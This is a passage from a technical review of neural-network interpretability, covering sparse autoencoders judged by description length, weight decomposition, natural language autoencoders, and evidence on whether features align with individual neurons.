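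A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up directions from a dictionary. Training usually rewards a small reconstruction error and the use of few directions. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way of sending activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then lists the directions used for each activation and their strengths. The receiver adds up those directions, scaled by their strengths.

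It takes log₂ D bits to pick one entry out of a dictionary of D, and some number of bits B to state its strength. If L₀ entries are active, the message for one activation therefore takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. One published autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active for each token (a word or a fragment of one). With 7 bits per strength, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376. The comparison is a little unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance.

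The sender also has to send the dictionary to the receiver. At eight bits per number, 25,000 entries of 768 numbers take about 154 million bits. Using the dictionary saves nearly 4,000 bits per token, so the savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens, and its size becomes negligible for a large collection of text.

### Why sparsity alone goes too far

A penalty on the number of active entries ignores log₂ D, the number of bits needed to identify each one. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 entries would add one bit for every active entry. By the formula, this would shorten the description only if the number of active entries fell from 65 to 62 or fewer. Under a pure sparsity penalty, any reduction would justify the larger dictionary, and any further reduction would justify doubling it again.

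This process ends with a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation, so only one entry is active at a time. For GPT-2 and passages of 128 tokens, naming an entry in that dictionary takes about 1,999 bits, and the message takes 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but their formula adds the two numbers.) The message is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's 1,405 bits, even before counting the impossibly large dictionary itself. Such a dictionary would also explain nothing, since it only gives each activation its own name.

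To find which dictionary size gives the shortest messages, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries needed many active entries, which looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Very wide ones needed few, but their entries looked like whole digits copied from the training images. The shortest messages came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would probably also describe the digits by their strokes, but this is one small dataset on which strokes are an obvious answer.

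The criterion also helps with feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general entry with many narrow ones, such as dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. If two properties, A and B, are each present 10% of the time, the dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always reduces the average number of active entries. If A and B are independent, that number falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the average message grows from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If A and B occur together 8% of the time, splitting shortens the message from 0.94 to 0.69 bits. A separate entry for "both" therefore reduces description length only when the combination is common enough.

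Minimising description length can also favour less sparse dictionaries. All birds are animals, so a sender can first state whether an animal is present and, only if one is, state whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", but a bird activates two entries instead of one.

In addition to a short description, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active, since 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs. This rules out most nonlinear decoders, however well they compress. So they use description length only to choose among codes that already satisfy a separate assumption about what people can understand.

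A short description of a network may also reflect the text it processes more than the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. An untrained network preserves some of the structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can exploit that structure.

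### Describing the weights

Even a perfect dictionary for activations leaves out how the network computes one activation from another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a short description of the weights that the network uses on each input. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far an activation extends in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, just as a dictionary can have more entries than there are neurons.

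Any matrix can be split in this way in endlessly many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- Parameter faithfulness: the pieces must add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few pieces as possible should matter for any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: removing any combination of the pieces that do not matter, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.
- Simplicity: each piece should contain as little machinery as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single piece.

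The third requirement is the strictest. Without it, someone could invent a separate piece for each training input that reproduces the network's output on that input alone. Only one piece would matter at a time, so the description would seem very short, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Removing all the other pieces together would not reveal this, but leaving some of them in would, because they would interfere with the output. For a similar reason, Méloux and colleagues disturb the parts that an explanation omits.

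Thousands of pieces have too many combinations to test them all, so VPD trains a second network to predict which pieces matter for each input. It then tests the predictions by removing the other pieces at random and by searching for the most damaging combination of removals.

To favor simplicity, VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece matters. For a piece that matters n times, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). One piece that matters 1,000 times scores about 9,970, while two pieces that each matter 500 times score a total of about 8,970. The penalty therefore favors separating unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues partly justify it by description length, since errors in a frequently used piece do more harm and its numbers need more bits of precision, but they chose its form largely by trial and error.

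### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were used, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Many have recognisable roles. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be", and the two interact in the part of the model that compares positions in a text.

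The short description loses a good deal of the model's performance. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together have a loss of 2.72. With only the subcomponents that matter for each token, the loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The third requirement also holds only partly. Searching for a damaging combination moved the predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps, and by 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects from parts that hardly matter.

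VPD has been compared with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output raised the loss by only 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, but by around 3 when each received the output of the transcoders before it. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. A transcoder can thus give a short and accurate description of a layer's contribution in one setting by learning computations that the layer does not perform. VPD has less freedom to do this because its pieces must be parts of the original weights.

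The evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting is fairly strong. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD kept using about 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count, while transcoders used nearly all their entries. In another test, 57% of the entries in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This test is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents tend not to match closely between runs anyway.

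Five runs of VPD that differed only in their random starting point produced decompositions that matched only partly. The researchers paired each direction with its closest counterpart in another run and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, against 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type. Sparse autoencoders also disagree between runs to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good, faithful decompositions. If so, their four requirements make the problem well posed only for some purposes.

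### What the description leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD minimises a proxy. They want a short description of the network's computation, including what its nonlinear steps do, but VPD minimises the length of a description of the weights used. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is, and no reason to think their penalties are the best available.

Their optional method for grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms shows where a person's needs come in. Whenever a group matters, it costs

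log₂ k + α × r

bits, where k is the number of groups and r is the number of subcomponents in this one. The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who already knows them all. The second is the cost of showing its contents to someone who is studying a single input. The researcher chooses α, which sets how much the second reader counts. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents that occur together half the time belong in one group if α is below about 6.6, and in separate groups otherwise. The network does not determine which reader matters more.

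Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the reader in the measure. They divide a network into parts and draw a diagram of how the parts connect. The compositional description length is then

L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(interpretation)

where the last term is the number of bits needed to get from what the parts compute to concepts the reader has. The total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the explanation, because anyone who receives the parts, the wiring and a method of interpreting them can work the explanation out.

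In one example, a network classifies animals and reports their colour, and its layers mix the two tasks. Someone could rewrite it as two separate mechanisms with the same outputs. The rewritten network may need more wiring, but its parts are simpler. The rewrite improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in wiring and parts as it adds in interpretation. If replacing linear parts with nonlinear ones saves 500 bits, but people need 800 more bits to make sense of the new parts, the explanation is worse.

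Nobody has a good way to measure the last term, so most methods reduce the other two in the hope that the last one will fall too. Gauderis and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They start from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that, roughly, people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if the knowledge behind it is not too complex. A network that performs a task well must exploit regularities in the task, and people often have concepts for the same regularities. Compression that keeps only the most important behaviour should isolate these regularities, so people should be able to interpret what compresses well.

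OthelloGPT fits this argument reasonably well. Anyone who plays the game can understand the simpler reading, "mine" and "yours". But people understood black and white just as easily, so intelligibility did not help them find the right reading. The argument is also weaker for a network that uses regularities people have not noticed. Gauderis and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression gave interpretable results, but do not test the link themselves.

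Gauderis and colleagues also prove that a compressive rewriting always improves the explanation if the code for the parts ranks networks by how easily people can interpret them. This follows almost immediately, because under that assumption the last term can never rise when the others fall. To use the result, someone must first find such a code. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional and hierarchical parts, which are the usual guesses about what people find easy to interpret.

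### What training finds simple

Training favours some codes over others, and this determines which code the network ends up with. Machine learning researchers often describe this as a bias towards short programs. *Simple versus Short* uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, to argue that this description is incomplete.

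A Bayesian learner with an even prior over parameter settings favours a solution that fills a large volume, because more of the prior's weight falls on it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this volume into a description length. They assign a solution

log₂ (total volume / volume of settings that nearly match it)

bits, so a solution that fills a thousandth of the space costs about 10 bits and one that fills a millionth costs about 20. As the number of data points n grows, sender and receiver need to specify the solution more precisely. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the cost then grows roughly as λ log₂ n, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

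In an ordinary statistical model, each parameter adds one half to λ, because the loss rises with the square of a small change in the parameter. With a million data points, that is about 10 bits per parameter. If the loss rises with the fourth power of the change, a much wider range of values works almost equally well, so the parameter needs only about 5 bits. A parameter that has no effect needs none. Counting parameters is therefore not enough to determine the description length, because some need fewer bits than others.

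*Simple versus Short* shows how error correction can reduce description length in this way. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of misreading a particular symbol of its program each time it uses the symbol, and a misreading spoils the result of that run. A program that uses the symbol once is wrong 1% of the time, while one that runs three times and takes a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The loss is flatter around the second program, so each of its symbols adds less to the description length. If two programs are equally accurate and have the same number of symbols, a Bayesian learner will therefore prefer the one that corrects errors.

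It is not known whether the usual training of neural networks shares this preference. *Simple versus Short* mentions "backup heads", parts of language models that take over when other parts stop working, as a possible sign that it does. The shortest account of a network's outputs would leave out a backup, because the main mechanism already predicts those outputs. Training could therefore favour redundancy that a short explanation omits.

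Urdshals and colleagues also found that language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters were generally harder to compress when their estimated learning coefficients were higher. When compression meant storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. A solution with a low learning coefficient therefore has a short description in a code based on the volume of the network's parameter space. Using this code avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language, at least when measuring the complexity of a whole network. The theory doesn't yet provide a similar way to measure the complexity of competing interpretations of one activation.

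The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model the learner as choosing whichever predictor has the smallest total of

L(predictor) + N × (excess bits per label)

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a predictor based on colour costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while one based on shape costs 4,000 bits and wastes 0.2. Colour gives the shorter total up to 10,000 examples, and shape does beyond that.

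They tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The network could use the digit's shape, a colour that was correlated with the answer, or a small watermark. To measure a feature's complexity, they trained networks that could use only that feature and added up the extra prediction error the networks made before learning it. A feature was simple if this kind of network could learn it from few examples. They then trained networks on the full task and shuffled each feature in turn to see which the networks relied on. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched features closely followed the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976.

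As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when trained on little data and moved to shape when trained on more. In another version of the task, they moved from shape to the watermarks, which were more predictive but required memorising many patterns. A person would probably describe the task by shape throughout, so a prior based on that preference would often be wrong about the network. The experiment used artificial features that were easy to separate, and even then the networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

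### Descriptions in English

Using English as the code suits the reader more directly. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, do this with two language models that start as copies of the one under study. In the setup described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and a reconstructor tries to produce the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation points in nearly the same direction as the original. Activation oracles are instead trained to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers.

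English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to work out afterwards what each entry means. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder trained for one model loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of that model.

But a text that helps a program reconstruct an activation doesn't necessarily tell a person what the activation represents. The activation depends on the preceding text, so the verbaliser can quote that text and the reconstructor can compute the activation from it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions and reconstructs the last. Its descriptions contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. It explained about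 80% of the variance in activations, while a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64%. The paper's other tests of the descriptions gave no sign that this was a serious problem so far, but the results also show how much of the reconstruction score can come from identifying the passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes its title from the difference between identifying a passage and explaining an activation.

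Like the replay decoder for OthelloGPT, a reconstructor that works from a quotation can succeed without showing what the network has computed from the words.

The method also depends on a prior that its designers supply. Training was unstable when the two models started as exact copies, so the designers first trained both on activations paired with summaries that the language model Claude had written of the preceding text. This encourages descriptions that read like summaries, although the descriptions are supposed to reveal, among other things, whether a network's activations contain what a summary contains.

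### Explanatory virtues

Besides length, scientists judge theories by other qualities, which philosophers call explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued in 2025 that interpretability needs explicit criteria of this kind. Explanatory faithfulness, for example, requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's intermediate activations, in addition to getting the outputs right. When many explanations fit the data, as with the 45,543 readings of one XOR network, such criteria give researchers a reason to prefer some over others and let others criticize that preference.

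*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that such virtues can restrict the allowed explanations or serve as priors over them, but uses a very small system to show that they may not single out one explanation. The system copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either part alone would be enough to produce it.

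Three explanations predict every output correctly: the system uses A, it uses B, or it uses both. If we prefer the smallest explanation, we reject the third, but the first two remain tied. Swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged, so no criterion that treats the two parts alike can break the tie.

An intervention can distinguish these explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that mentions only A. The explanation with both parts survives, but a researcher who had already discarded it in favor of smaller explanations would be left with only the two wrong ones. Under description length, it would have been longer by only the few bits needed to mention a second part, and a handful of interventions would have made up the difference.

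The interventions to try are easy to see in this system. Researchers don't yet know how to find them in a large network, where one part may back up another only on certain inputs. Until they find the right interventions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well.

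## Whether features line up with neurons

Many descriptions of a network would be much shorter if each feature had its own neuron. A neuron is one unit of a layer and supplies one number in that layer's activation. Basis alignment is the degree to which features lie along single neurons. A researcher can read an activation one number at a time if alignment is strong. When it is weak, the researcher has to find the directions that carry the features and include them in a full description of the code.

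### The price of a set of axes

A basis is a set of axes for describing the points of a space. The neurons of a layer provide one basis, with an axis for each neuron, and any rotation of these axes gives another. To specify a rotated basis in d dimensions, we need d − 1 numbers for the direction of the first axis, d − 2 for the second (which has to be at right angles to the first), and so on. The total is

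(d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 1 = d(d − 1)/2

Specifying an arbitrary orthonormal basis for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations takes 294,528 numbers, or about 2.4 million bits at eight bits each, while specifying the neuron basis takes a few bits. For a single feature, an arbitrary direction takes 767 numbers, or about 6,100 bits, while picking out one of the 768 neurons takes about 10 bits.

A prior based on description length therefore strongly favors the neuron basis, but data can outweigh that preference. If a rotated basis shortened the description of each activation by 100 bits, it would take about 24,000 activations to offset the bits needed to specify that basis. GPT-2 produces that many while reading about 18,000 words. A researcher can also hedge by giving the neuron basis half of the prior probability and spreading the other half over all the rotated ones, which adds only one bit to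 the description length of each rotated basis.

The neuron basis's lead matters most when the data fit every basis equally well, as they would if the features were independent and followed identical normal distributions. The neuron basis would then stay ahead no matter how much data was collected. That would be a poor reason to believe in it, since it is easy to specify because engineers store a network's weights neuron by neuron. If someone could rotate the stored network without changing what it computes, a different set of axes would become just as easy to specify.

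### How a nonlinearity fixes the axes

Rotating a network is easy if it has no nonlinear steps. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the next multiplies the result by V. For any rotation Q, we can replace W with QW and V with VQ⁻¹, and the output stays the same:

(VQ⁻¹)(QW)x = VWx

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network of this kind, then examines whether any basis would work equally well in nonlinear networks.

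Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With ReLU, the next layer can undo the rotation Q only if rotating before the ReLU has the same effect as rotating after it, that is, if ReLU(Qz) = Q ReLU(z) for every vector z. A 45° rotation fails this test. If z is (1, −1), applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

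We can also work out which invertible matrices pass the test. Let a and b be two entries in the same row of such a matrix, belonging to two different neurons. If the first neuron has the value 1 and all others are zero, the condition for that row is max(0, a) = a, so a can't be negative. If the first neuron has the value 1 and the second −1, the condition is max(0, a − b) = a. When a is positive, b must therefore be zero. So each row has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive, and the matrix can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor. These changes amount to relabelling, whereas a rotation mixes neurons together. (Other nonlinear functions allow slightly different changes. With tanh, for example, we can flip a neuron's sign but not rescale it.)

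*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged if the network's architecture encourages features to align with it. The neurons of a ReLU layer form a privileged basis, but the coordinates of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) do not. The paper adds that features often do not align even with a privileged basis.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the role of the nonlinearity directly by using nonlinear functions that single out directions other than the neurons. After training, activations clustered only around the new directions. This suggests that neurons are special in ordinary networks because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time.

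### Rotating a transformer

A transformer contains both kinds of space. Each of its blocks has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a wide layer of neurons, applies a nonlinearity to each neuron, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The attention part and the MLP both read from a running total called the residual stream and add their outputs to it. OthelloGPT's 512 numbers per move and GPT-2's 768 per token are values of the residual stream.

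The MLP's neurons have a privileged basis, but no neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity acts on the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so we can rotate the stream and adjust all those matrices to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters. They trained it with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, because the standard step depends slightly on the coordinates, and then applied random rotations. The model's prediction loss was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it far less than training from a different random starting point did.

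The rotated model behaves almost identically to the original, but each of its coordinates is a mixture of the original's coordinates. A reading that gives a meaning to each coordinate of the stream therefore can't fit both models. The computation doesn't require features to line up with these coordinates, so any tendency to line up must come from how the model was trained or initialised.

### Random directions and visual concepts

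The first experiments on whether features line up with neurons used image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that produced the highest values of a single neuron with those that produced the highest values along a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. A network trained on photographs gave similar results. They concluded that the neurons were no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents.

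They judged this by eye from rows of images, without a score. If a network places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. The experiment shows that the space as a whole is well organised, but it could easily miss a moderate advantage for the neurons.

A stricter test needs a fixed list of concepts and a way to count matches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions people labelled with each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds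 0.04, and a layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts its units detect.

A threshold of 0.04 is low, but raters largely agreed that the units were meaningful. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network, they accepted a description for 194 of the 256 units. Of these units, 114 were described as representing objects.

*Network Dissection* (2017), the earlier paper on the method, reports that as the experimenters gradually applied a random rotation to this layer, the number of concepts its axes matched fell. The rotation loses no information, because a classifier that first undoes it makes exactly the same decisions as before. If most directions were equally meaningful, the rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts, though different ones.

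The experimenters chose the concepts, so a rotated axis could track something they left out. Even so, the neurons matched human concepts better than random directions did, in a network of the same design as one that Szegedy and colleagues had inspected by eye. We would expect this in a layer with a nonlinearity.

### Coordinates that stand out

Researchers noticed that a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any of the others, even though the stream should have no preferred axes. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. A large feature along a random direction would contribute only about 3% of its size (1/√1280) to a typical coordinate.

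Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If every feature has a random direction, the coordinates of an activation look like draws from a bell curve, and their kurtosis is 3. If only one coordinate were nonzero, the kurtosis would be about 1,280. The real activations had kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same activations at random.

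They then looked for the cause and ruled out the standard normalisation step, because the outliers remained after they replaced it. Rounding was another possible cause, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. To test this, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations, but they nearly vanished there too when each layer had its own rotation.

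This left the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step is the same size for both, so it goes along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45°, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again takes equal steps along both new axes. In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), so Adam has moved in a different direction only because we changed the axes.

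Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the most likely cause of the outliers but did not claim to have proved it. Later studies support their view. According to *S2D* (2026), models trained with Adam have reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100, while models trained with plain gradient descent stayed much lower. Making Adam adapt less to individual weights also reduced the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that almost eliminates the outliers by computing its running averages in a rotated basis.

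Adam may not fully explain the outliers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes studies in which stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, reduced the outliers. In another study, the size of a token's outliers correlated closely with how often the token appeared in the training data.

The outlier coordinates may not represent anything in particular. *S2D* attributes their extreme size mainly to optimisation, since models work equally well without the extreme values. But these values could easily mislead a researcher who chose axes by description length. When each coordinate is stored separately, numbers with a few extreme values usually take fewer bits than the more even numbers that a rotation produces. The original coordinates could therefore compress better because of the optimiser, even if every feature lay in some other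 direction.

### Preferred axes in brains and networks

Neuroscientists face a similar question about whether individual neurons have meaningful roles or only the activity of a whole population does. Many of their standard methods for comparing brains with networks can't answer it because rotating the data doesn't change the results.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, compared neural systems in a way that depends on their axes. They matched each unit in one system with the unit in another whose responses correlated most strongly with its own, then measured that correlation on new stimuli. They repeated the procedure after rotating one of the systems. They found consistent axes between different people, between image and sound networks with different designs, and between brains and networks that process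 the same sense. They also found that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed to use the information.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of a task can give a brain and an artificial network the same axes. A hard task has few good solutions, so systems that learn it are likely to end up with similar ones. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether the axes themselves help. They trained 180 networks to classify small images while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Those pushed towards it classified more accurately, whichever layer the researchers chose. But the study's measure of alignment reflects the information in a whole layer as well as the roles of its units, so some of the networks pushed away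 from the reference may have done worse because they lost useful information, not because they had worse axes.

Preferred axes also appear where no nonlinearity acts on the units. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used image networks to predict one person's brain activity in response to photographs. They kept only the units that contributed most to the predictions and checked how much accuracy remained. In some transformers whose layer output had no nonlinearity, a small set of units did much better than a similar set after a random rotation. Among networks of the same design, the effect was stronger in those trained on captioned or unlabelled images than in those trained to classify.

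de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the matching method to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. They first compared one model with each of the others on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons.

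They then compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another when they rotated the models. These correlations are very low, partly because the method predicts each small region of the brain from a single coordinate. (Each region contains a great many neurons, so this comparison says little about individual brain cells.)

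A third comparison used linguistic features such as whether the grammar is correct, whether a word names a member of a category, and how pleasant a word is rated. The original axes did better than random rotations by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, depending on the kind of feature. Decoders for these features also relied on fewer coordinates before rotation than after.

However, the original axes were far from the best. de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that best matched each target, and when the target was another model or a set of linguistic features, that rotation matched much better than the original axes. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 groups of linguistic features as a separate one for each. This is less surprising given that a space with hundreds of dimensions has room to give each of about two dozen features its own axis.

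The advantage of the original axes developed mostly during training. In models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, it averaged 0.003 at the start, not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some coordinates of the stream to take most of their input from a few MLP neurons. Those coordinates would then partly take on the neurons' roles, but the researchers have not tested this. If this is right, the coordinates carry some meaning, but it comes from neurons that could be studied directly.

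### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many individual MLP neurons a language model needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the top ones as the circuit, and fixed the rest at their average values. If the circuit is good, the model still prefers the correct verb when the other neurons are fixed, and loses that preference when the circuit is fixed instead.

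In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons met both conditions almost perfectly, and about as many sparse autoencoder features were needed for the same job. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier studies, partly because those studies used the MLP's outputs, which are coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons, as expected from the symmetry argument, since the nonlinearity acts on the neurons and not on the outputs. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and autoencoder features.

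Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so identifying 200 of them takes roughly 3,800 bits. Specifying 200 arbitrary directions in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream would take about 6.6 million bits. For this task, the autoencoder's dictionary makes the description much longer without making the circuit noticeably smaller.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of a single neuron from a group that promotes capital names could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions they tried.

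But the 23 neurons were chosen because people could make sense of them, and the other 234 may be harder to interpret. Some neurons in the grammar circuits also have several roles. One takes positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The test sentences were all in English and differed mainly in whether a noun was singular or plural, so the neuron's response to Russian could not interfere. A small circuit can therefore perform a narrow task even if some of its neurons represent more than one thing.

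### When neurons should specialise

A nonlinearity makes the neuron basis different from its rotations but doesn't explain why features would tend to lie along neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) gives a reason based on the facts that a biological neuron can't fire a negative number of times and that firing uses energy. Zhou and Klindt's theorem uses similar conditions for variables that are never negative, but these conditions can also make neurons specialise when the variables can be positive or negative.

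Suppose two independent variables, s₁ and s₂, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons have to represent them without negative activity. If each neuron represents one variable, it needs to add 1 so that its lowest value is zero. Its energy (again, the average squared activity) is then 1/3 + 1² = 1.33, so the pair uses 2.67.

Now rotate the code by 45°, so that one neuron represents (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and the other (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Each still has a variance of 1/3, but its lowest value is now −1.41, so it has to add 1.41. The energy rises to 2.33 per neuron, or 4.67 in total. For a rotation by any angle θ, the total is

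2/3 + 2(1 + |sin 2θ|)

This is lowest when θ is a multiple of 90°, where each neuron represents one variable. A mixed neuron needs a higher baseline at all times, in case both variables reach their extremes at once.

The result changes if the variables are still uncorrelated but can't both be large, so that |s₁| + |s₂| never exceeds 1. Neurons that represent one variable each still have to add 1, but the rotated neurons now have to add only 0.71, so the mixed code uses less energy. Even where energy matters, then, neurons line up with the variables we would name only if those variables can take extreme values together.

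ReLU neurons can't be negative either, and penalizing large weights or activations can act like penalizing energy use. The argument applies less directly to the MLP neurons in Llama, which multiply two values and can have either sign. It doesn't apply to the coordinates of a residual stream, which need no baseline to keep them above zero.

### More features than neurons

The energy argument also depends on having enough neurons for all the variables. A network may need to represent many more features than it has neurons, which it can do by giving them directions that are not at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies this arrangement, called superposition.

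For example, five features can share two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To read a feature, we measure how far the activation extends in its direction. When one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and those for the other two are −0.81. If we subtract 0.31 from every reading and apply ReLU, only the active feature remains, at 0.69. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that networks need a nonlinearity of this kind to deal with interference between overlapping features.

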